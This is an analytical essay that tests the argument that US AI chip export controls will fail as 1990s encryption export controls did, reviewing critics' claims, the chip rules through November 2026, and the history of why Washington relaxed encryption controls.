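# Will AI Chip Export Controls Fail as Encryption Export Controls Did?

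## The argument and the two sets of controls it compares

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government licence before exporting the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and for most of that time officials have refused licences by default. Through the 1990s the United States also restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles a message so thoroughly that nobody can read it without the key. Software companies and privacy campaigners fought those controls for years in what people still call the crypto wars ("crypto" is short for cryptography), and in 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

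The encryption analogy is the argument that the chip controls will fail as the encryption controls did, and for the same reasons. Supporters of the chip controls reply that anyone can copy a program, but very few factories can make an advanced chip.

### The critics

James A. Lewis is better qualified than most to make the comparison. Lewis helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which the United States and its partners coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, and later directed the technology programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. "Export controls are not a panacea, they are a relic," Lewis wrote in CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*. The essay dates from about the second half of 2023. Lewis describes the Chinese electronics company Huawei's plan to put Chinese-made 5G chips in its phones as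 recent news, and Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made processor on 29 August 2023, according to Hogan (2023) in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress*.

Lewis argues from a list of cases. Washington tightened controls on machine tools in the 1980s, and most American toolmakers went out of business. It restricted satellite parts, and Europe built its own suppliers. In a short entry on encryption, Lewis wrote that foreign firms began to push American software makers out of the market just as the internet was taking off, and kept doing so until Washington lifted the restrictions.

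A longer version of the list appears in Lewis's *H200*. The H200 is a chip from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and President Trump cleared it for sale to China in December 2025. Lewis wrote most of the text earlier to argue against the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the Trump administration abandoned that May, and republished it when the H200 came up for debate. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) carries a version without the passages on the diffusion rule. Both versions end with the forecast that "the likely outcome of chip controls is a stronger Chinese AI and chip ..."

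According to the later essay, American firms beat their foreign rivals and came to dominate internet software once the encryption restrictions ended. This recovery is in slight tension with Lewis's 2023 warning that market share lost to export controls is often lost for good, though Lewis also holds that the encryption controls hurt American companies while they lasted.

Lewis supports some export controls. In the CSIS essay, he credits the restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which Washington arranged with Japan and the Netherlands, with setting China back years, and he recommends selling China the chips while withholding the machines that make them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that calls the chip controls "largely" a failure from the first day, makes the same distinction between chips and equipment. "It's much easier to control the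 fishing rod than the fish," according to the summary of ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025).

Lewis and ITIF need to defend this position more fully than they do. If a ban on chips pushes China to make its own chips, a ban on tools should push it to make its own tools, and there is some sign that it has. The Internet Governance Project, the research group around Milton Mueller at Georgia Tech, reported in May 2026 that domestic firms' share of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment had risen from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The group opposes tighter controls on the tools as well. Lewis and ITIF can answer that the tools are much harder to replace than the chips, and ITIF calls them a chokepoint only "in the near term". But then their case depends on how hard each product is to replace, which the history of encryption cannot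 show for either chips or tools.

Steven Boykey Sidley makes a less guarded version of the argument in *Crossed Wires* (October 2025), a column for the South African *Daily Maverick*. Sidley, a professor of practice at the University of Johannesburg, sees the same pattern in encryption, satellites and AI chips, in which the United States withholds a technology and others "build it anyway – and better, faster, cheaper." European and Israeli firms wrote their own strong encryption while American companies had to ship weakened international editions of their products. Chinese firms that had been content to buy from Nvidia now spend billions on their own designs. Sidley concedes that the chip controls "might hobble China for a short while", but a delay is a large part of what supporters of the controls want.

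Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, say flatly that the encryption controls failed, but they don't apply the lesson to chips. They argue that the controls failed because knowledge of cryptography spread through academic papers and open-source software while industry pressed for change. They draw a lesson about things people can copy at almost no cost, which in AI means open-weight models, trained models that developers publish for anyone to download and run.

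The Internet Governance Project, ITIF and the academic paper *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) also call the chip controls futile, but they don't draw the comparison with encryption, so their arguments don't depend on whether that precedent is sound. *Whack-a-Chip* argues that Washington wants to limit the Chinese military's use of AI software but restricts hardware instead, and that hardware controls are "leaky proxies" for limits on that use.

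### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the analogy out formally. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in order to keep it from adversaries.
2. The restrictions failed.
3. They failed because foreigners could make or obtain a substitute, and because demand was strong enough to make the effort worthwhile.
4. Advanced AI chips resemble strong encryption in both respects.
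5. Therefore the chip controls will fail too.

Few people dispute that Washington restricted encryption and later relented. If it relented more because of American courts or elections than because of foreign substitutes, the precedent applies less well to chips. The critics also offer surprisingly little to show that chips and encryption are similar goods. Lewis points to thirty years of spreading technology and to the difficulty of policing a product that factories turn out "in the billions". That remark was about ordinary computer processors in the early 2000s. Nvidia has sold an estimated two million H200s in total, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), another Washington think tank. Two million chips may still be hard to track, but that is a different problem from policing billions of processors.

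Lewis could reply that the argument never depended on encryption alone, since six or seven cases point the same way and a pattern is better evidence than a single analogy. This is the strongest reading of Lewis's essays, but *H200* introduces the cases as "salient examples of export control failures", so they were selected for having failed. Elsewhere in the two essays, Lewis mentions controls that worked at least in part, on designs for military jet engine components, on weapons technology bound for Iran and North Korea, and on chipmaking tools. Estimating how often export controls fail would require listing both successes and failures by the same rule.

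### Four meanings of "fail"

Whether a policy has failed depends on what it was for. The October 2022 controls had three aims, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (2025): to hold back Chinese AI and supercomputing by cutting off high-end chips, to stop China from making such chips itself, and to stop it from developing its own chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the export rules, cites China's military modernisation and surveillance as the underlying reason. The critics use "fail" in at least four senses, often within a single paragraph.

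The simplest way for export controls to fail is for the target to get the good anyway, or something that serves as well. *Whack-a-Chip* relies on this argument, saying that Chinese companies do useful work with chips that fall just under the legal limits and that better methods let them do more with each chip. The Internet Governance Project also points to rented data centres in Southeast Asia, where ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is reportedly working with a Malaysian provider on a project of about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips. But the group does not claim that China has escaped every bottleneck. Lewis's *H200* also concedes that export controls can make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products worse, but argues that this never outweighs the damage at home.

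Lewis, Sidley, ITIF and the Internet Governance Project all claim that export controls help rival suppliers develop faster, and this is the main objection for Lewis and ITIF. It is hard to know what China would have done without the controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the Chinese government published a plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the chip controls. ITIF's figures show state investment funds of 139 billion yuan that year, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The growth is consistent with ITIF's claim, but also with the government continuing its existing plan.

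A control can also fail by costing the exporting country more than the target. ITIF cites the $5.5 billion charge that Nvidia reported in 2025 after Washington restricted one of its chips, the H20. Sidley cites the fall in Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from about 95 per cent to 50, and then to zero for high-end chips, though by Sidley's account Beijing had itself banned imports of those chips by then, so the US controls were not the only cause. The Internet Governance Project reports an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 have reduced the market value of the Chinese targets by $18 billion and that of the affected American companies by $158 billion. Most of that period came before the chip controls, and a fall in share prices is a poor guide to how much computing power either country ends up with. A government that regards the controls as a matter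 of military security might also consider the $158 billion loss worthwhile.

Last, a government can repeal a control because it is politically unsustainable. This is the most literal sense in which the encryption controls failed. Sidley writes that they "collapsed under [their] own weight", and Woodward and Rogoyski also count the dismantling as part of the failure. Yet none of these critics predicts that Washington will repeal the chip controls. Lewis and ITIF urge it to loosen them, and the Internet Governance Project reports that Congress has five bills before it to extend or entrench them. *Whack-a-Chip* comes closest to a prediction, warning that any attempt to close the loopholes will run into powerful financial interests.

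A control can fail in one of these senses and succeed in another. It could deprive China of computing power for ten years and leave it with a formidable chip industry at the end, and whether that counts as failure depends on how much the ten years were worth. Two of the charges are also in tension. If Chinese companies could smuggle or rent all the American chips they wanted, they would have little reason to buy inferior Chinese ones, and Lewis says that they would still prefer the American product. The controls can increase demand for Huawei's chips only to the extent that they make Nvidia's scarce. Both charges can be partly true, for different buyers or in different years, but a critic who asserts both at full strength needs to explain how they are compatible.

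### Licences, keys and chips

Export controls are rules about who may send which goods, software and technical knowledge to which destinations, for which users and which uses. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, gave the Senate a similar definition in February 2023. An export licence is the government's permission for a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them to grant it. Under a "presumption of approval", they grant it unless they have a reason to refuse. "Case-by-case review" falls between the two. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set a presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and a presumption of approval for most other destinations that required a licence. A buyer's ownership can matter as much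 as its location. The Blaze, an American news outlet, reported that guidance from mid-2026 requires licences for subsidiaries of companies with ties to embargoed countries.

Officials writing such rules need a number that separates what they control from what they don't. For encryption, that number was key length. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and an *n*-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work for an eavesdropper who has to try them all. A machine that tests a billion keys a second would get through all 1.1 trillion or so 40-bit keys in about 18 minutes, but would need around 10²² years for 128-bit keys. When the Wassenaar countries amended their list in 1998 to cover "strong" encryption, they defined strength by key length and left shorter keys uncontrolled, as *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) recounts.

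The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes a chip as a device, generally smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components that store, move and process data. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training it (adjusting the numbers until the outputs are good) and running it both consist mostly of multiplications, so AI work calls for chips that can perform huge quantities of them at once, as graphics processing units (GPUs) do. High-bandwidth memory, stacked close beside the processor, feeds it data quickly enough to keep it busy. Developers link thousands of these chips together and usually call the resulting processing power "compute".

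US rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. It performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second, which gives the same TPP. The formula multiplies speed by bit length so that a manufacturer can't change the score by quoting the speed at a different precision.

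Analysts add up a mixed stock of chips by converting it into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing power. This unit ignores differences in memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to fit under the limits, has a TPP of about 2,400 and counts as about 0.15 of an H100. ITIF nonetheless calls the two chips comparable and notes that the H20 has slightly more memory. The Congressional Research Service describes the H20 as an H100 with fewer processing cores, optimised for memory bandwidth and for running finished models. Running a model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, while training usually needs the arithmetic, so the H20 is a much better substitute for the H100 in running models than in training them.

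The two most recent rules also set limits by TPP. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export a chip to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Loveless, *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*). The policy followed the president's H200 announcement (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). A November 2026 rule covers remote access, which is the use of chips in a data centre over a network. It applies above a combined TPP of 12 million (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), or about 760 H100s.

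### The chip rules, October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | Rule or decision | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS releases the first rule, covering advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment bound for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 17 November 2023 | A revised rule takes effect; its limits use TPP and performance density, and it covers more countries | Bureau of Industry and Security; Congressional Research Service |
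| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and further equipment, and puts 140 more Chinese entities on its restricted list | Congressional Research Service; CSIS |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS issues the AI diffusion rule, which sorts the world's countries into three tiers | Congressional Research Service |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 to China | Congressional Research Service |
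| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule | Morrison Foerster |
| August 2025 | BIS approves sales to China of the H20 and AMD's MI308, with 15 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government | Congressional Research Service |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China | ArentFox Schiff |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces the presumption of denial for chips of the H200's class; shipments of each chip to China may not exceed half of the number bought for use in the United States | Loveless; CNAS |
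| Mid-2026 | Guidance requires licences for subsidiaries of companies with ties to arms-embargoed countries | The Blaze |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips bound for data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries; adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand; and formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule | Morrison Foerster |

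## The historical record: why the United States relaxed its encryption controls

The United States relaxed its encryption controls over about eight years, from a small concession in 1992 to a general release in January 2000, and for most of that time officials were trying to keep the controls in some form. The encryption analogy depends on the claim that the government retreated because foreigners could get strong encryption anyway. That was one of several reasons, along with lawsuits, a popular bill in Congress and the collapse of the government's own alternative scheme. Most of the people who have since explained the retreat took part in the fight over the controls.

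### From munition to retail product

After the Second World War, almost everyone who bought cryptography bought it for an army or a government, and the State Department classed all of it as a munition, however weak it was. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that a company needed a separate licence naming the product and the final customer. Getting one took weeks or months, and a firm that sold through resellers often didn't know who the final customer was. Officials could also refuse a licence without considering foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get a comparable product from a supplier outside the control. They did have to consider it for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses and come under the Commerce Department.

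Whitfield Diffie had helped create the government's problem in 1976, when he and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages over an open line. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, at first tried to slow the research. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Hellman and other Stanford researchers might break export law. Stanford consulted its lawyers, and the talk went ahead. After failing to control the research, the government found that it could still control encryption products.

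The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products that used either of two RSA algorithms with keys of up to 40 bits got quick approval. According to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history of the crypto wars from the think tank New America, officials refused most applications for longer keys, though they were more lenient about banking software.

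On 15 November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. The Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS) implemented the change through its rule *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List*. The move would have required officials to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, but Clinton's order removed that requirement. The order, which appears in the bureau's *2000 Foreign Policy Report*, declared that encryption exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that the facts about foreign products were too sensitive for a court to review. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign availability, but an exporter could no longer win a licence by proving that a foreign firm sold the same product.

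The limit then rose to 56 bits. In 1997 and 1998 companies could export products of that strength if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover the keys. Vice President Al Gore dropped that requirement in September 1998, and a rule that December let companies export 56-bit products to buyers worldwide. According to the Bureau of Export Administration, the rule also let banks, health organisations and online merchants in 46 countries buy products with keys of 128 bits or more.

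On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that export rules would largely stop depending on key length. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, companies could export encryption of any strength to private individuals and businesses, and "retail" products to anyone, including foreign governments. Exports to seven states that Washington accused of supporting terrorism remained prohibited.

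### How much protection each key length gave

Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could have cracked a 40-bit key in about a month by trying every key. The third column of this table scales up their estimate. The last column assumes a machine that tests 90 billion keys a second, roughly the speed of one built in 1998 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

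| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all, one 1992 personal computer | Time to try them all, EFF's 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² | 1 month | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 2⁵⁶ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 5,500 years | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 million years | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ years | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

On average a search finds the key halfway through, so the typical time is half of each figure.

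Outsiders soon began to show publicly that short keys could be broken. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, used about 120 workstations and a couple of parallel computers to break a 40-bit Netscape browser session in eight days. Netscape estimated that the computing cost about $10,000. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours on about 250 machines. That June a volunteer project called DESCHALL won a $10,000 prize for finding a 56-bit key after searching for about three months on thousands of ordinary computers. In July 1998 EFF's machine, which cost less than $250,000, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

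Two months later Gore exempted 56-bit products from the key-recovery condition. The timing fits EFF's suspicion, voiced in 1997, that the government allowed the export of only what the NSA could break. If a charity could build such a machine for a quarter of a million dollars, the NSA could presumably build a better one. But this can't explain the last step, the release of 128-bit products in 2000. Nobody could search 2¹²⁸ keys then, and nobody can now, so the government was making a concession it had previously refused.

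Even weak encryption caused the NSA some trouble. Diffie and Landau point out that interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, which is too little time to decrypt a message even if the key is short. If few people encrypt, the encrypted messages stand out and the agency can record them all, but if many people do, there are too many to record. So the agency had reason to care how many people used encryption as well as how strong it was.

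### The Clipper chip and key escrow

Officials knew that buyers would eventually demand stronger keys, and in April 1993 the White House proposed to meet that demand with the Clipper chip, which the government had designed to encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy of every chip's key and give the halves to investigators with legal authority.

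Few people supported the escrow plan. When the government asked for comments, two of the 320 replies were favourable, according to Kehl and colleagues, and 80 per cent of Americans opposed it in a poll of March 1994. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could disable the government's access while keeping the encryption. The administration then tried versions in which private companies would hold the keys, and offered looser export limits to firms that took part. The export limit was now the government's main inducement for companies to accept escrow, so the government had a good reason to keep the limit even if it did little to stop foreigners from encrypting.

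The scheme also needed other governments to take part, since few foreign customers would want American products if the US government held the keys. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to endorse escrow, and that October the European Commission rejected it.

Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, asked people who had been involved why the United States relaxed its controls. They approached 55 people and interviewed 11, including a former general counsel of the NSA, the official who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, and Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's interagency committee on encryption. McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Only one of the 11, Richard George, a technical director at the NSA, disputed that industry had much influence. He credited court rulings and public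 anger over privacy.

Officials relaxed the controls because they were persuaded that American companies would otherwise lose foreign markets, a claim they seem never to have tested. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at it. Baker thought that key escrow might have sold abroad if each country had held its own citizens' keys, but nobody would have believed a market study from the NSA.

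These are recollections from about 25 years later, and some of the witnesses have a stake in how the events are remembered. Jim Bidzos, who ran RSA Data Security and lobbied hard against the controls, thinks the lobbying was decisive. The interviews also concern key escrow, which Jarvis and Martin treat as dead by late 1997, rather than the export rules, which were relaxed two years later. But without escrow, the administration had nothing to trade the export limits for.

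### Foreign products and lost sales

The best count of foreign encryption products dates from June 1999. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. The survey also listed 512 foreign companies that made or distributed these products. At least 167 of the products used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American government standard since 1977.

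Hoffman and colleagues found the products by posting a call for information on specialist mailing lists, going through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and, above all, searching the web. This is a reasonable way to show that products exist, but it gives little indication of how many people used them, since a product with three customers counts as much as one with three million. Some of the growth in the count also came from finding products that already existed. Mexico rose from one product to six because the researchers discovered five from a single company. Americans for Computer Privacy, which was campaigning against the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the researchers were at Network Associates, which sold encryption software. None of this makes the count wrong, and anyone could check that the products existed.

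People disagreed about how good foreign encryption products were. Hoffman and colleagues, who had bought or downloaded many of them over the years, judged their average quality comparable to that of American products. The Commerce Department had claimed that American encryption was "on the whole" superior, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that called the controls futile, pointed out that the department had redacted the supporting analysis in the public copies. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier complained in *International Cryptography* (1999) that the administration first denied that foreign products existed and then, when surveys found hundreds, said they were bad.

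A 1996 joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets. But customers couldn't tell how strong a product was, so a foreign product labelled as strong encryption could win a sale even if it was poor. On this account, a foreign competitor could hurt American firms without matching their products, just by saying, truthfully, that the law required the American version to be weak.

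The German company Brokat sold strong encryption to German banks, which could not get it in the American browsers from Netscape and Microsoft. According to a presidential advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote, Brokat's share of the European internet banking market grew from almost nothing to half in four years, while encryption made up at most a tenth of its revenue. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a product that rerouted traffic from 40-bit American browsers through its own 128-bit software, so the banks' customers could get strong encryption without changing browsers.

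Estimates of the total loss are much weaker evidence. The Economic Strategy Institute projected in 1998 that the controls would cost American business between $35 billion and $95 billion over the next five years, as Kehl and colleagues report. Even the low figure comes to $7 billion a year. In the 1999 fiscal year, the Bureau of Export Administration approved 1,517 licence applications for encryption, worth about $3.7 billion, and denied 20, worth about $13 million. It returned another 212, worth $202 million, without a decision. The value of the denied applications surely understates the loss, since companies don't apply for licences they expect officials to refuse, and customers who need a product quickly don't wait for a licence. But the projection depends on guesses about sales that never happened, and nobody could check it afterwards because the controls ended before the five years were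 over.

Allied governments mattered as well as foreign firms. According to Koops (2005), in *Crypto Law Survey*, COCOM, the Cold War body through which Western countries coordinated their export controls, decided in 1991 to stop controlling mass-market encryption software, but the United States kept stricter rules. For most of the decade, the United States therefore restricted software that its partners had agreed to decontrol, although some of them kept controls of their own. American diplomats almost closed this gap in December 1998, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor, agreed to control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits.

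The agreement soon weakened. In 1999 a report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, an eavesdropping network run by the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, and many Europeans concluded that Washington was spying on their companies. Diffie and Landau argue that this led European governments to favor strong encryption. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and to close trading partners.

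Here the documents do show cause and effect. In the January 2000 rule, Washington promised to make sure that American exporters wouldn't suffer if the EU acted. The administration announced matching changes in July and put them into force in October. The Commerce Department's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) describes the October rule as comparable to the European one.

### Free source code and the First Amendment

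Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. It used keys far longer than the export rules allowed and soon spread around the world. Customs agents began investigating Zimmermann in 1993. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read, and the government took no action. Prosecutors dropped the case against Zimmermann in 1996 without giving a reason.

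The people Jarvis and Martin interviewed thought PGP had little effect on policy, despite its large place in the folklore of the crypto wars. It was too hard to use, and McConnell remembered it as background noise. Baker said the NSA worried about large companies rather than criminals and hobbyists, whom it expected to write their own encryption and make mistakes it could exploit.

Open-source software in general was a bigger threat to the controls. Once programmers anywhere could read and change the code of an operating system, an American group could publish the system without encryption and foreigners could add it themselves. As Diffie and Landau observe, export rules depend on there being a manufacturer whom the government can hold responsible, and software written by loose groups of volunteers in several countries doesn't have one.

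The government's legal position on source code was also awkward. It let an engineer named Phil Karn export a book of encryption code but not a disk of the same code. Karn sued, and a judge in Washington dismissed the case in March 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had more success with his suit to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, without a licence. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code is speech. She later ruled that the munitions regulations were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication, and then ruled the same of the Commerce Department's rules.

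A panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed with Patel in May 1999. On 30 September, two weeks after the White House announced the end of the controls, the court withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but they never did. According to Diffie and Landau, the government used the new rules to persuade the court that the case was moot. Bernstein went back to the district court, which in 2003 dismissed what was left of the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

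Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to publish encryption programs and teach them to classes that included foreign students. Jarvis and Martin write that a judge granted Junger a preliminary injunction in late 1996, but in the reported decision of July 1998 the district court ruled for the government. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code, and sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new rules. Those rules were already almost three months old, so the Sixth Circuit's decision can't have caused them.

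The Bernstein appeal could have influenced the government's decision. The ruling came four months before the announcement, and a Supreme Court defeat would have been worse for the government than a retreat on its own terms. McConnell told Jarvis and Martin that these cases never came up as material to the policy in the papers sent to the president, but he was describing the years before the appeals court ruled. In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration allowed publicly available source code to be exported without review, provided the publisher told it where the code was. The bureau cited the open-source approach to software as part of its reason. But the provision also gave Bernstein most of what the lawsuit had asked for, and it's hard to believe that the litigation had nothing to do with it. The First Amendment doesn't similarly protect a company selling a closed-source commercial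 product to a foreign bank, and such sales were the larger part of what the government released. No one has brought a comparable free-speech case against the chip controls.

### Congress and the experts

Congress had asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, for an independent study. Its panel of 16 included 13 people with security clearances and many former officials, and opponents of the controls expected it to side with the administration. But in 1996 the panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended that 56-bit products "should be easily exportable" and that the government relax the controls gradually without eliminating them.

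Diffie and Landau see no immediate effect on policy from the council's report. That is a little harsh, since within months Gore announced the conditional release of 56-bit products and called it broadly consistent with the council's advice. But the administration required key recovery, which the council had not, and took two more years to drop that requirement. The report did make it harder for officials to claim that anyone who had seen the classified information would agree with them.

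Representative Bob Goodlatte first introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act in March 1996. It would have removed most export limits by law and barred compulsory key escrow. It eventually had 258 sponsors in the House, a majority of the 435 members but short of the 290 votes needed to override a presidential veto if every member voted. The bill stalled for three years. In 1999 it got through all five committees with jurisdiction and was on its way to the House floor when the administration announced that it would make similar changes itself.

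Diffie and Landau read the relaxation as a tactical surrender. An administration that changes its own regulations can change them back or keep the parts it likes, which it could not have done under a statute. The dates support this reading. The witnesses in Jarvis and Martin gave Congress little weight, but they were explaining why escrow ended in 1997, when the bill had no prospect of passing.

### Which explanations hold up

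Commercial pressure is the best-supported explanation. It appears in government papers from before the change, in the interviews conducted long after it, and in the official reasons. The *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* cites market demand and advances in technology as the grounds for revising the rules, while still protecting security and law enforcement. The omission of Bernstein from the official reasons proves little, because a government in the middle of a lawsuit would hardly have listed fear of the courts. But the President's Export Council Subcommittee on Encryption, whose members included law enforcement officials as well as exporters, had recommended in August 1999 raising the limit for mass-market products to 128 bits, because that was already the standard for online commerce. The government announced that it would relax the controls a month later, over the objections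 of the Justice Department and the FBI.

Foreign products mattered mostly because they made this commercial case believable. The administration had exempted itself from the legal duty to consider them, and in early 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration was still reporting that the controls "can be very effective" because few countries could make sophisticated encryption and most of those were friendly. There is some reason to doubt that finding, since the law required the department to make it in order to keep any controls. The university that produced the 1999 survey now describes it, in its *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, as "arguably leading to changes" in the rules. That claim is plausible but unproven, as Congress did hear the findings on 10 June 1999, three months before the announcement.

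Other explanations rest mainly on accounts given afterwards. Diffie and Landau suggest that Gore needed Silicon Valley's support for the 2000 presidential election, that the Pentagon wanted to buy commercial software with decent security, and that the intelligence agencies lost interest as the proposals came to suit the police more than themselves. All three are plausible. Lewis also claimed later, in the CSIS essay, that foreign companies were displacing American software makers, but the evidence from the time does not support so strong a claim. Brokat did take a niche from American firms, but the government's 1996 study found that American firms were dominant overall, and no survey of the late 1990s showed them losing the software market as a whole.

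So the encryption analogy is partly right in its third step, that the controls failed because foreigners had substitutes and wanted them badly. Foreign substitutes were real and growing. But they forced the government to relax the controls largely because American companies feared for their exports and had the support of a majority of the House.

### Whether the controls failed

Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, write that the policy "succeeded for forty" of its fifty years. They call the use of export rules "remarkably effective" in holding back encryption, both at home and abroad. The typical American computer company made more than half of its sales overseas. It could build a strong version of a product for Americans and a weak one for customers abroad, but that cost money, the two versions had to work together, and foreign customers could see that theirs was inferior. Many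 companies therefore shipped only the weak version. As a result, the export rules lowered the security of software inside the United States, where no law restricted encryption.

The best case for saying that the controls worked depends on what they were for. If the aim was to keep strong encryption from a foreign government or a careful terrorist, they had failed by the mid-1990s at the latest, because anyone could download PGP. The NSA seems to have had a more modest aim. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that the agency would gladly have let everyone else write encryption if it could have been sure that no company with revenue above $10 million a year would. It feared strong encryption built into ordinary software and switched on for people who had never thought about it. American companies made most of that software, and the controls kept strong encryption out of their export editions until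 2000.

The controls probably delayed the spread of encryption by less than the eight years between the 40-bit deal and the general release. Banks and some other buyers got strong products sooner, and most people wouldn't have encrypted much in 1993 anyway. Diffie and Landau themselves blame the rarity of encryption partly on the difficulty of building it into communication systems and the cost of doing so before other people had it. Encryption also spread slowly after the controls ended. Apple and Google didn't announce encryption by default on their phones until September 2014. Evidently the controls weren't the only obstacle, and nobody has worked out how much of the delay they caused.

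The damage to American industry seems not to have lasted. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, by Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, repeated the 1999 survey in 2016 and found 865 products, 546 of them foreign. Hardly any of the foreign products had been on the earlier list. Israel's Check Point, the most impressive of the foreign competitors that Hoffman and colleagues profile, was the world's leading seller of firewalls in 1997, with 23 per cent of the market. But it made 45 per cent of its revenue in the United States, where its American rivals could sell encryption of any strength, so export controls can't be the whole reason for its success.

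A different kind of harm came to light in March 2015, when researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two first agree on a method of encryption. An attacker on the line could tamper with that exchange so that the site offered an export-grade key of the kind used in the 1990s, which a vulnerable browser would accept. These were 512-bit keys for RSA, a public-key system. Such systems need much longer keys than ordinary ciphers for the same protection (Diffie and Landau estimate about 650 bits to match a 64-bit key). By 2015 an attacker could break a 512-bit RSA key in hours and then read passwords sent over the connection. In May researchers announced Logjam, a similar attack that also forced connections to use export-grade keys.

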